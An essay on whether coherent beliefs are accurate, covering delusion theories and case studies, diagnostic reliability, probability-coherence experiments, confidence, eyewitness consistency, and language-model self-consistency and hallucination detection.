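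These cases show that both coherent and incoherent delusions occur, but they can't show how common each kind is. Upthegrove reports that delusions affect about 70 percent of people with schizophrenia, 65 percent of those with bipolar disorder and 20 percent of those with major depression. About 0.18 percent of people have delusional disorder at some point in their lives, which involves delusions without other symptoms of psychosis. These figures count people with delusions whether or not their beliefs are coherent.

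Case reports can't show how common coherent delusions are, because doctors write up the cases that strike them, and an articulate patient with an elaborate story makes a better report than a confused one. To estimate the figure, researchers would have to take patients as they arrive and rate how well each one's beliefs fit together, including beliefs unrelated to the delusion. They would also need to rate people without delusions, whose beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

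### A reasonable response to a strange experience

The psychologist Brendan Maher argued from 1974 onwards that people with delusions reason much like anyone else, but have strange experiences to explain. In the Capgras delusion, for example, brain damage may remove the emotional response to familiar faces. A man then sees someone who looks exactly like his wife but feels like a stranger, which would make sense if she were an impostor. If Maher is right, a clinician who had the same experience might well reach the same conclusion.

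The usual objection is that some people have the same kind of brain damage, and presumably the same experience, without forming the delusion. Two-factor theorists conclude that something must also be wrong with how deluded people choose or revise their explanations, but they disagree about what it is.

Max Coltheart and colleagues argued in 2010 that adopting the delusion can be reasonable because it fits the experience so well. In their view, the mistake is failing to give it up as contrary evidence comes in. Ryan McKay replied that this neglects how improbable the delusion was to begin with. Suppose a man thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone has replaced his wife with a double, and that the missing feeling is 10,000 times as likely if she is a double. After noticing that the feeling is missing, he should still think there is only about a 1 percent chance that she is a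 double.

McKay also pointed out that a general reluctance to revise beliefs would have stopped the man from adopting the delusion. He proposed instead that deluded people have a bias towards explanatory adequacy, meaning they favour whatever best explains the experience and give too little weight to how improbable that explanation was beforehand. If so, the man goes wrong partly because he gives too much weight to explanatory fit, which is one of the things that make a belief system coherent.

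Another candidate for the second factor is a tendency to jump to conclusions, which psychologists study with jars of beads. One jar holds 85 percent red beads and 15 percent blue, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one jar, and the participant says when he knows which jar it is. People with delusions tend to ask for fewer beads. This can be reasonable, because two red beads in a row already make the mostly red jar 97 percent likely. With a 60:40 mixture, two red beads make it only 69 percent likely, so a quick decision is much riskier.

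The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also reports that Justin Sulik and colleagues argued in 2023 that the link between hasty decisions and delusion-like beliefs became much weaker, or vanished, once they removed participants who had answered carelessly. Defenders of Maher's view add that ordinary people's reasoning varies a good deal, and that deluded people's reasoning may fall within that range.

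### Delusions as hinges

John Campbell proposed in 2001 that the belief comes first and changes the experience. A man's wife would look like a stranger to him because he already believes she is one. Campbell compared such delusions to Wittgenstein's hinges, which would explain why evidence has so little effect on them. It would also mean that the patient and his clinician lack the common ground to settle their dispute, whereas on Maher's view they may share standards and differ only in their experiences.

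But it is unclear where the belief would come from if no experience prompted it, or how the belief could make a familiar face look strange. Deluded people also treat their beliefs differently from hinges. Andrew paid £1,000 for evidence that he was psychic, but nobody would pay that for evidence that the earth existed a century ago. Some patients even doubt their delusions. Porcher quotes one who had acted for long periods as if beliefs about microwaves and a brand of baked goods were unquestionably true, but had never been entirely sure of them.

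A hinge should also support many other beliefs. A systematised delusion like Schreber's does this to some extent, so Campbell's comparison suits it better. However, Campbell and others applied the top-down account mainly to delusions about a single topic, such as Capgras, and these often have little effect on anything else.

### The three Christs

In July 1959 the social psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients at Ypsilanti State Hospital in Michigan who each believed that he was Jesus Christ. He called them Clyde, Joseph and Leon. Diski (2011), in *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti*, gives their ages as 70, 58 and not quite 40. For about two years the three men met daily with the researchers, ate together, and worked together on simple tasks.

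The New York Review of Books explained the plan in its 1964 review of Rokeach's book. Each man believed that he was Christ, but also that only one person can have a given identity. Rokeach wanted to bring these beliefs into conflict and predicted that "something would have to give". The men all agreed that there could be only one Christ.

But they had no contradiction to resolve. A man can consistently believe that he is the only Christ and that two other people falsely claim to be. Each man was right that the other two were not Christ, and each had his own explanation for them. Clyde decided that they were dead and, as Slate reports, that machines inside them were doing the talking. Leon called them "hollowed-out instrumental gods". Joseph concluded that they were insane, because they were in a mental hospital.

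Joseph's argument was good, but he didn't apply it to himself. By the men's own rule, at least two of the three had to be wrong, so their certainty was clearly a poor guide to whether they were Christ. According to Slate, the psychiatrist Milton Erickson told of a patient who did apply the argument to himself. After arguing with another supposed Christ, he noticed that he was saying the same things as "that crazy fool" and concluded that he must be crazy too. Voltaire told a similar story about Simon Morin, who recovered his senses for a while after meeting a man who claimed to be God the Father. Both stories are anecdotes, but if they are true, what helped the men was seeing their resemblance to someone else rather than finding a contradiction.

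Leon changed the most. He announced that he was now Dr Righteous Idealed Dung, the humblest creature on earth. Rokeach thought Leon still secretly believed he was Christ and had found a way to avoid arguing about it. Leon had reason to avoid conflict, because the meetings gave him company and attention that the ordinary wards did not.

The researchers then tried to influence Leon and Joseph through authorities they already trusted. They sent Leon letters in the name of Madame Yeti Woman, whom he believed to be his wife. Leon was suspicious at first, but came to accept her as real. He followed her instructions for spending the money enclosed, and struggled not to cry over one of the letters. He was furious when he went to a meeting she had arranged and found nobody there, and he later announced that all his wives were dead.

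Joseph received letters in the name of the hospital's director, whom he called Dad. He went to church for a while because Dad suggested it, but refused to sign a statement that he was not Jesus Christ. Instead, he wrote to President Kennedy and offered to be his speechwriter. He had given up an auxiliary belief, his trust in Dad, and kept his central belief, that he was Christ, as Gershman's formula would predict for someone so sure of it. Rokeach admitted that he had not changed "a single one of Joseph's delusions".

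The study had only three participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how people with delusions generally respond to a rival. Rokeach came to regret the study. In an afterword to a 1981 edition, which Wilson quotes in *Stranger in a Strange Land*, he wrote that he had failed to cure the three men of their delusions, but they had cured him of his own "God-like delusion" that he could change them by rearranging their lives. He had realised that he had no right to do so, even in the name of science.

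### How clinicians decide

In 1913 the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers listed three signs of a delusion: the person is certain of it, nobody can correct it, and its content is wrong or impossible. Later definitions also referred to culture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe problems with each kind of criterion.

| Criterion | What it concerns | Difficulty |
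|---|---|---|
| The belief is false | Content | A delusion can happen to be true |
| The person is certain of it | How the person holds it | Conviction can rise and fall |
| Conflicting evidence doesn't change it | How the person holds it | It may be unclear what would count as evidence against it |
| Others in the person's culture don't share it | Culture | A whole group could be deluded |

None of these criteria requires a delusion to be incoherent. To apply them, a clinician has to look beyond the patient's account to the facts, to other people, or to how the patient responds when challenged. The DSM describes delusions as fixed, which is useful in practice because a clinician can often observe that a belief is fixed without first finding out whether it is true. But stubbornness doesn't show that a belief is false, and the patient may fairly ask what evidence would change the clinician's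 mind.

The DSM also distinguishes bizarre delusions from others. One of its examples of a bizarre delusion is the belief that an outside force has replaced one's organs with someone else's without leaving a scar. Its example of a non-bizarre delusion is an unfounded belief that the police are watching. Cermolacce and colleagues show that successive editions have used different kinds of criteria for bizarreness. In the third edition (1980), the content had to be patently absurd. In its 1987 revision, the test was whether the person's culture would find the belief totally implausible. In the fourth edition (1994), it was whether the belief was understandable and derived from ordinary life.

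The distinction mattered because, under some of these editions, a bizarre delusion could by itself meet the main symptom requirement for schizophrenia. Researchers can test whether psychiatrists apply the distinction consistently by having them rate the same delusions. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If two psychiatrists each call half of a set of delusions bizarre, they would agree on 50 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 70 percent, their agreement is 20 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.4.

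Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2006), in *Diagnosing delusions*, reviewed the studies then available on diagnostic agreement. Average agreement on whether a patient had a delusion was substantial by a common convention (kappa = 0.69). Average agreement on whether a delusion was bizarre was lower (kappa = 0.52), and it fell to 0.39 when they excluded studies with serious flaws. They suggested dropping the concept of a bizarre delusion until someone found a reliable way to diagnose it.

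Several of the flaws they found gave raters a common reason to agree. In one study with a kappa of 0.78, the raters had discussed psychiatric symptoms together every week for a year and a half. Spitzer, First and colleagues (1993), in *The reliability of three definitions of bizarre delusions*, had twelve raters judge 180 delusions and obtained kappas of 0.64, 0.65 and 0.45 for three definitions. But the raters were the researchers themselves or their associates. Mojtabai and Nicholson (1995), in *Interrater reliability of ratings of delusions and bizarre delusions*, gave 30 case descriptions adapted from that study to 50 randomly chosen psychiatrists and obtained a kappa of only about 0.4. Flaum, Arndt and Andreasen (1991), in *The reliability of "bizarre" delusions*, also found kappas below 0.40 among 45 psychiatrists, whether or not the psychiatrists had a structured definition.

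Training raters to be more consistent can still be useful, since a patient's diagnosis shouldn't depend on which doctor they see. But raters may also all learn the same mistake, and even psychiatrists who agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) could all be wrong about whether a particular patient's neighbours are harassing him.

### When the clinician's account is wrong

Maher gave the name "Martha Mitchell effect" to one such mistake, in which a clinician takes a true but improbable report for a delusion. Mitchell's husband John ran President Nixon's re-election campaign in 1972. She said that after the Watergate burglary a security man had kept her in a Californian hotel room and had pulled the telephone out of the wall while she was talking to a reporter. Nixon's aides put her story down to drink and mental illness. In 1975 James McCord, one of the convicted burglars, confirmed much of it. Her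 case shows that "she is ill" can explain everything a person says, even when she is telling the truth. It doesn't show how often clinicians make this mistake, because the people who dismissed her were mainly political aides with something to hide.

David Rosenhan's "On Being Sane in Insane Places" (1973) is the best-known evidence against psychiatrists' judgment. Rosenhan reported that eight healthy people, including himself, went to twelve hospitals and complained of voices saying "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Every hospital admitted them, nearly always with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. They then behaved normally, but the hospitals kept them for an average of 19 days. Nurses recorded one man's note-taking as "writing behavior", as if it were a symptom. Once the staff believed he was ill, they could interpret ordinary conduct as illness as easily as Andrew fitted the clinic's reticence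 into his own account.

Rosenhan then told another hospital to expect impostors over the next three months. For 41 of its 193 new patients, at least one staff member was confident that the patient was an impostor. Rosenhan said he had sent none.

In *The Great Pretender* (2019), the journalist Susannah Cahalan found good reasons to distrust Rosenhan's study. His admission records show that he had reported far more than three odd words. He told the doctor that he had heard voices for months, had put copper pots over his ears to keep out the noise, and had thought about suicide, so admitting him was reasonable. Cahalan could trace only one of the other seven supposed patients, and she suspects that Rosenhan invented some of them. She also found a ninth, Harry Lando, who had liked his hospital and whose results Rosenhan had left out. The six people she couldn't find may have existed, but Rosenhan's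 figures are no longer reliable. His article persuaded people for decades partly because it told a consistent story that fitted what many critics of psychiatry already believed.

When Cahalan became paranoid and began to hallucinate in 2009, doctors at first blamed drinking, stress or a psychiatric disorder. A neurologist then asked her to draw a clock, and she crowded all the numbers onto the right-hand side. This suggested a problem in the right half of her brain, and further tests confirmed that her immune system was attacking her brain, so the first explanations were wrong. The drawing helped because a psychiatric disorder was unlikely to produce it, while damage to one side of the brain could easily do so.

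### Therapies that examine the belief

If a delusion is partly a poor response to evidence, helping patients to examine the evidence might weaken it. In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, therapist and patient often test the belief together. A newer treatment, SlowMo, works on the patient's reasoning instead. Over eight sessions, supported by a mobile app, patients learn to notice when they are jumping to conclusions and to consider other explanations.

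*Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia* (Garety, Ward and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 361 people in Britain who had persistent and distressing paranoia. Half received SlowMo in addition to usual care, and half received usual care alone. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the score after 24 weeks on a questionnaire about paranoid thoughts, which is scored from 32 to 160. Both groups began at about 105. The SlowMo group's score fell to 82 and the other group's to 86.

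After adjustment, the difference was about 5 points in favour of SlowMo. If the therapy had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise about 6 times in 100, just above the usual threshold of 5 for statistical significance. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. At 12 weeks, when the sessions had just ended, the difference was 8 points and statistically significant.

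Some secondary results were better. Assessors who were not supposed to know which treatment a patient had received rated conviction in the delusion lower in the SlowMo group at both 12 and 24 weeks. Conviction is more relevant here than the questionnaire score, which also reflects how distressing the thoughts are. But this result is weaker evidence than success on the primary outcome would have been, because the researchers examined many secondary measures. SlowMo patients also spent about nine more hours with a therapist than the others, and the company alone might have helped.

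Even the group that received only usual care improved by about 20 points, and its members became somewhat less convinced of their delusions. People often join a trial when they are feeling especially bad, so some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway. Still, the result suggests that delusions are not always as fixed as the definition implies.

Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, tested a different kind of therapy with 94 patients in Germany. Over 25 sessions in six months, it aimed to improve how patients regulated their emotions and thought about themselves, without examining the delusion at all. The primary outcome, the rated severity of delusions at six months, favoured the therapy over a waiting list by 0.45 standard deviations, but the estimate was so imprecise that the data were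 compatible with anything from a large benefit to a modest harm. The patients did worry less, sleep better and think more highly of themselves.

Mehl and colleagues also report that cognitive behavioural therapy in general has only a small effect on delusions compared with routine treatment and does no better than other psychological therapies. They describe SlowMo as superior to routine care, but in the 2021 trial it was superior on several secondary measures and not on the primary outcome.

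These results don't fit neatly with any of the theories. One might expect slowing down to help more than it did if a delusion were simply a conclusion the patient had reached too quickly, and not to help at all if it were a hinge. But a small average benefit could mean that a few patients changed their minds completely while most didn't change them at all.

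## Whether consistent people are more accurate

Questions with known answers make it easier to test whether consistent people are usually more accurate. Clinical cases can't show this, because nobody scores all of a patient's beliefs against the facts. Psychologists' results from such questions seem to conflict. Poker players whose probabilities were more consistent were also more accurate, but economists whose probabilities were perfectly consistent were not.

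The difference between scatter and bias might explain this. If people's errors are mostly scatter, their answers will conflict with one another as well as with the facts, so consistent people should be more accurate. But people who share a bias can give answers that are all wrong without conflicting. The distinction explains some of the studies better than others.

### Poker players

In Texas hold'em, a form of poker, the dealer turns up three cards that all the players can use. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, asked people how often, in 1,000 deals, these cards would have certain features, such as containing one suit, two suits or three. Each deal must have exactly one of these three results, so the three answers should add up to 1,000. The true figures are about 52, 551 and 398.

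Zhu and colleagues measured incoherence by how far the sum of the three answers was from 1,000, and inaccuracy by the total distance between the answers and the truth. Someone who answers 100, 500 and 500 has an incoherence of 100 and a total error of 201. Someone who knows nothing about cards and answers 333, 333 and 334 is perfectly coherent but has a total error of 563.

The participants were 45 people who had never played poker, 37 who had played a little, and 186 experts from an online forum for professionals. They answered nine questions about cards and nine equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn. Perfectly accurate answers are always coherent, so measuring coherence and accuracy on the same answers would produce some correlation automatically. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared each person's coherence on one set of three questions with their accuracy on another set.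 Of the 30 correlations for each group, 25 were significantly positive for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts, and none was significantly negative.

They also tried other measures of consistency. One counted how often people rated a narrow event as more probable than a broader one that includes it, like the patient who was surer of broadcasts and tampering than of broadcasts alone. Among experts, avoiding this mistake correlated with accuracy at 0.24. Giving similar answers to equivalent questions about cards and balls correlated with accuracy at 0.37, so differences in this kind of consistency account for about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy. In the two smaller groups, the correlations on these measures ranged from 0.06 to 0.28 and could have been due to chance.

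An older study of 35 students who forecast the 1989 World Snooker Championship also found positive correlations between coherence and accuracy, but it scored both from the same forecasts. When Zhu and colleagues replaced those forecasts with random numbers, two of the three measures of coherence still correlated with accuracy. The third did not, and its correlation with accuracy in the students' real forecasts was 0.39.

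Experience of poker doesn't seem to explain the link, because it also appeared among people who had never played. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people estimate a probability by imagining some cases and counting. In their model, someone who imagines N cases and finds the feature in M of them gives the estimate

(M + 1) / (N + 2)

which stays fairly close to a half when N is small. If the true probability is 5 percent, people who imagine one case will give an average estimate of 35 percent, and people who imagine ten will give 12.5 percent. For three events of which exactly one must happen, the estimates will add up to 133 percent on average with one imagined case and 108 percent with ten. People who imagine more cases are therefore both more coherent and more accurate, although neither causes the other.

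The model assumes that people draw the imagined cases from the true probabilities. If everyone pictured a deck with too many hearts, imagining more cases would make their answers more coherent, but it would also bring those answers closer to the probabilities for the imagined deck instead of the real one. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which more expert doctors gave more accurate estimates than others but not more coherent ones, as one would expect if expertise made the imagined cases more realistic but not more numerous.

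### Economists and prostate cancer

For *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) questioned 133 people, nearly all economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. An interviewer told them that among men in their fifties having their first PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, 5 percent test positive and 2.5 percent have the cancer. He then asked how likely a man with a positive test is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to test positive.

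The first answer should be exactly half the second. Both count the men who have cancer and test positive, but the first gives them as a share of the 5 percent who test positive, and the second as a share of the 2.5 percent who have cancer. An economist who answered 34 and 68 percent would be consistent and match the published estimates, while one who answered 10 and 20 percent would be just as consistent without matching them.

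Berg and colleagues measured accuracy with two other questions, about an American man's lifetime chance of being diagnosed with prostate cancer (17.7 percent according to published figures) and of dying from it (2.8 percent). Among 125 respondents, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, which is practically zero. The 24 who were perfectly consistent were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, and the rest by a factor of about 2.5. That difference could be due to chance, but the two least accurate people in the sample were both perfectly consistent.

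The economists did share a bias, since their average answers to the two lifetime questions, 27 and 6 percent, were too high. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the consistent respondents tended to guess lower than the others. A simpler explanation is that the economists could give consistent answers by arithmetic alone, using two figures they had just heard, but accurate answers required some knowledge of cancer, which the arithmetic couldn't supply.

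The survey also can't rule out a weak link. Berg and colleagues calculate that they had a 97 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of one third. When Zhu and colleagues simulated the survey with their model, they got a correlation of only 0.086, which a survey of this size would detect about one time in five. The 95 percent confidence interval around the economists' result runs from about −0.22 to 0.13, which includes the model's prediction.

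### Making the probabilities add up

A forecaster's incoherent probabilities can be useful if someone corrects them. In an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, researchers described a man from an invented region and asked how likely he was to belong to each of its four tribes. The analysts knew how large each tribe was and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in it. Assuming the characteristics are independent, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

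The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. The total averaged 177 percent in the half of the group that used a standard intelligence technique for comparing hypotheses, and 154 percent in the other half.

The researchers replaced each analyst's answers with the nearest coherent ones. Suppose an analyst gives 30, 40, 50 and 40 percent, which add up to 160. Taking 15 points off each leaves 15, 25, 35 and 25, which add up to 100. This reduces the average error from 15 points to 8.5. For the real analysts, the correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9.

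The correction also reduced the error of randomly chosen probabilities, from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion as it did for the analysts, so it doesn't show that the analysts knew much about the tribes. Any four probabilities that add up to far more than 100 percent are too high on average, so lowering them usually reduces the error.

This experiment shows that checking for consistency can expose a shared bias as well as scatter. The analysts' totals were too high on average, and anyone could detect this by adding up the four numbers. This is possible when a bias breaks a rule that the answers should satisfy and someone checks that rule. The economists' overestimates of cancer risk did not break any such rule.

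### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

Another method is to average several people's forecasts and give the coherent forecasters more weight. Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third.

| | Armstrong | Aldrin | Either | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
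| First forecaster | 90% | 5% | 95% | 1 |
| Second forecaster, as stated | 60% | 40% | 70% | |
| Second forecaster, corrected | 50% | 30% | 80% | 0.18 |

The second forecaster's three answers are incoherent, and the nearest coherent ones differ from them by 0.1 each, so the distance between the two sets is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17. One common formula weights each forecaster by e^(−10 × distance), which gives the first forecaster a weight of 1 and the second about 0.18. A plain average of the first forecaster's answer and the second's corrected one puts the probability that Armstrong was first at 70 percent. The weighted average puts it at 84 percent, which is more accurate because Armstrong was first.

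But if the first forecaster had confused the two men and answered 5, 90 and 95 percent, those answers would be just as coherent. The plain average for Armstrong would then be about 28 percent, and weighting would reduce it to 12 percent.

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) tested several such formulas on data from earlier experiments. In two of these, 58 psychology students had judged sets of related statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. Weighting reduced the average error of the group's answers by up to 21.4 percent compared with a plain average. It worked better when the related statements were spaced far apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give coherent answers even an hour apart, but one who is guessing will probably have forgotten his earlier answer and may contradict it.

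In the other experiments, 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two invented species of turtle from figures the experimenters gave them. Weighting their answers by coherence reduced the error by up to 38 percent. Anyone who applied Bayes' theorem correctly would get answers that were both coherent and right, so coherence was a more direct sign of accuracy than in the quiz. However, four participants answered 50 percent to everything, which was coherent but wrong by about 25 points. When the formula strongly favoured coherence, a large group was sometimes less accurate than a smaller one, because it was more likely to include one of these four.

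Collins and colleagues also weighted each student's answers on a topic by how coherent that student was on the other 59 topics. This helped only a little when the related statements were far apart, and hardly at all when they were together. A student's coherence about the moon landing was therefore some evidence that he knew who landed first, but his coherence on the other topics was very weak evidence. In the turtle experiments, where every question required similar reasoning, coherence on one kind of question was a better guide to accuracy on another.

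Other results suggest that coherence can sometimes be a more general sign of accuracy. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports that people's coherence was related to their accuracy in an experiment that included real forecasts. Zhu and colleagues note that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, also do better than others on standard tests of coherence. But superforecasters are more intelligent than average and more motivated than less accurate forecasters, which could explain both their accuracy and their coherence.

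### Confidence and the popular answer

People also use a kind of consistency to judge whether their own answers are right. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that people choosing between two answers bring to mind a sample of considerations, each favouring one answer or the other. In his model, the more consistently these considerations support their choice, the more confident they are. Their confidence reflects how likely they think it is that a fresh sample would lead to the same choice.

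Koriat assumes that people draw these considerations from a pool they largely share. Suppose that 70 percent of the considerations in the pool favour the wrong answer, and that each person draws five at random and goes with the majority. About 84 percent of people will then choose the wrong answer, and on average 77 percent of their considerations will support it. The few who choose the right answer will have drawn less typical samples, and on average only 64 percent of their considerations will support it. The people who are wrong should therefore be more confident than those who are right.

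To test this, psychologists need questions that most participants get wrong. These are called consensually wrong items, and questions that most participants get right are called consensually correct. Whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra might be a consensually wrong item in many countries, but surely not in Australia. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One’s Answers*, found that more confident answers were more often right on consensually correct items, but more often wrong on consensually wrong ones.

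*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports the same reversal across 16 experiments with questions from several domains. *Confidence judgments in syllogistic reasoning* reports it for logic problems, where participants could in principle have worked out the answer from the premises. *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (Koriat, 2011) reports that the model's predictions hold for judgments about what people see, and that earlier work had confirmed them for social attitudes. Attitudes often have no correct answer, and in those cases confidence can't track accuracy.

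Confidence usually seems a good guide because the popular answer to most questions is right. Suppose a quiz has 90 questions on which 70 percent of the considerations favour the right answer, and 10 on which 70 percent favour the wrong one. On average, people's considerations will support their right answers 76 percent of the time and their wrong answers 69 percent of the time. If the quiz had 50 questions of each kind, the two percentages would be equal. A psychologist who used only the first quiz might conclude that people can tell when they are right.

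Koriat's studies fit the explanation based on scatter and shared bias better than the others do. Confidence depends on the same kind of consistency in both types of question, but the link with accuracy reverses when most people make the same mistake.

### Witnesses and liars

Lawyers often try to discredit a witness by showing that she has contradicted herself. Ronald Fisher, Neil Brewer and Gregory Mitchell argued in "The Relation Between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony" (2009) that a contradiction is weak evidence about the accuracy of the rest of a witness's testimony. A witness who says that the robber's coat was blue and later that it was green may still be right about his car, because people remember different details largely separately.

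Suppose a witness describes 50 details in two interviews and contradicts herself about two of them. If both versions of those two are wrong and she is right about 90 percent of the other 48, she is still right about 86 percent overall. A witness who never contradicts herself and is right about 90 percent of the details is only slightly more accurate.

When a witness forgets the colour of a coat, that is a clear case of scatter, but it doesn't predict much about the witness's other statements. Scatter alone therefore doesn't make consistency a good guide to a person's general accuracy. Something must also make their errors on different questions increase and decrease together, as the number of imagined cases does in Zhu and colleagues' model.

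Consistency can be misleading when people lie. Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall suggested that liars try to repeat what they said before, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time, adding some details and losing others. If so, a liar's accounts may be at least as consistent as an honest person's. Two liars can also make their accounts match by agreeing on a story beforehand.

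Aldert Vrij and colleagues tested a way around this in "Outsmarting the Liars" (2009). They separately interviewed the members of each pair about a lunch in a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten the lunch together, and others had invented it. The liars' answers agreed well enough on the questions they had expected, but less well when the interviewer asked about the restaurant's layout or told them to draw it. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80 percent of the pairs from their answers to these unexpected questions. The method detects people who have agreed on a story, but two honest people who misremembered the restaurant in the same way would still pass.

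## What happens when a model is asked again or checks its own work

A witness in a second interview usually remembers what she said in the first. A language model that gets the same question in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answer, so if the two answers match, memory isn't the reason. Whether this makes repetition a better test of a model than of a person depends on why a model's answers vary.

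### Why the answers vary

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A different draw early on can lead to different reasoning and a different final answer.

A setting called the temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer on whether a loudspeaker can be audible to only one person in a room, and the model assigns a probability of 60 percent to "yes" and 40 percent to "no". At a temperature of 1, it will answer "yes" 60 percent of the time. At 0.5, it will do so about 69 percent of the time, since 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69. At zero,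 the software always takes the most likely token, and the result is called the greedy answer. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the samples agree more often, even if the answer is wrong.

The answers are not independent sources, even though no draw affects the others, because they all come from the same probabilities. Even someone who knows the truth can use one answer to help predict the next. If a model gives a wrong answer 90 percent of the time, for example, a user who gets that answer once should expect to get it again. As with the biased bathroom scale, asking a thousand times only gives a better estimate of what the model tends to answer.

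### Votes and warnings

In "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" (2022), Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed having a model write out its reasoning several times, then returning the most common final answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. Bahuguna notes in "When Self-Consistency Backfires" (2026) that this kind of voting helped on benchmarks where models were already fairly accurate.

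Taking a majority vote among a model's repeated answers strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. On a yes-or-no question where each answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority of five is right 68 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If each answer has only a 40 percent chance, the figures are 32 and 2 percent.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. If 40 percent of samples are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a vote over many samples will almost certainly pick the right answer, but if the other 60 percent all give the same wrong answer, the vote will almost certainly pick that one. Voting therefore relies on wrong answers differing from one another.

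Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used repeated answers as a warning instead, in "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" (2024). Their method first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one. If p is the share of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

−Σ p ln p

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The entropy is about 0.90, which is high enough to suggest that the model may be guessing. The entropy would be zero if the model gave the same answer all ten times, whether that answer was Canberra, which is correct, or Sydney, which is wrong.

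### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases like the ten votes for Sydney. They call a model's wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if every further sample means the same thing. They drew 15 more samples for each wrong greedy answer, at a temperature of 0.5.

The sampling temperature affects how many errors count as self-consistent. If, at a temperature of 1, a one-word wrong answer has a probability of 90 percent and the only alternative has 10 percent, there is a 21 percent chance that all 15 samples will give the wrong answer. At a temperature of 0.5, that chance rises to 83 percent. An error that counts as self-consistent in this study might therefore not count in one that used a different temperature.

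Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on general-knowledge and science questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Asking again would therefore reveal a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes. Perhaps larger models settle on one wrong answer to some questions where smaller models' answers vary, but Tan and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

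They also tested semantic entropy on each kind of error. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied and 0.46 at detecting self-consistent ones. The score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

The second figure follows almost entirely from how Tan and colleagues chose these errors. They picked cases where the samples all agreed, so a method that looks for disagreement had little to detect. Such a method can even do worse than chance, because some right answers come with a stray wrong sample and look more suspicious than an error repeated in every sample.

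Methods that don't count agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors. The probability the model had given to its own words scored 0.82 on errors that varied and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.76 and 0.63. A small classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.92 and 0.79. The model's internal activity apparently contained some trace of the error that its answers didn't show, but to find it the researchers had to train the classifier on answers they already knew to be right or wrong.

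### How often an agreed answer is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest of the later audits, covering 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each model answered each question 50 times.

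Ding then compared how much the samples agreed on each question with whether the most common answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. All twelve correlations were stronger than one would expect by chance. Agreement is therefore some evidence of accuracy, though it was weak on these questions.

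The link between agreement and accuracy was weakest for the full-sized GPT-4.1 on GPQA. On 77 percent of the questions, at least 80 percent of the samples agreed, and 52 percent of those agreed answers were right. That is only slightly better than the model's accuracy across all the questions, where its most common answer was right 48 percent of the time. These figures imply that its most common answer was right about 35 percent of the time when agreement was lower. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini varied more but was slightly more accurate, so someone who chose between them by sample agreement would have picked the less accurate model.

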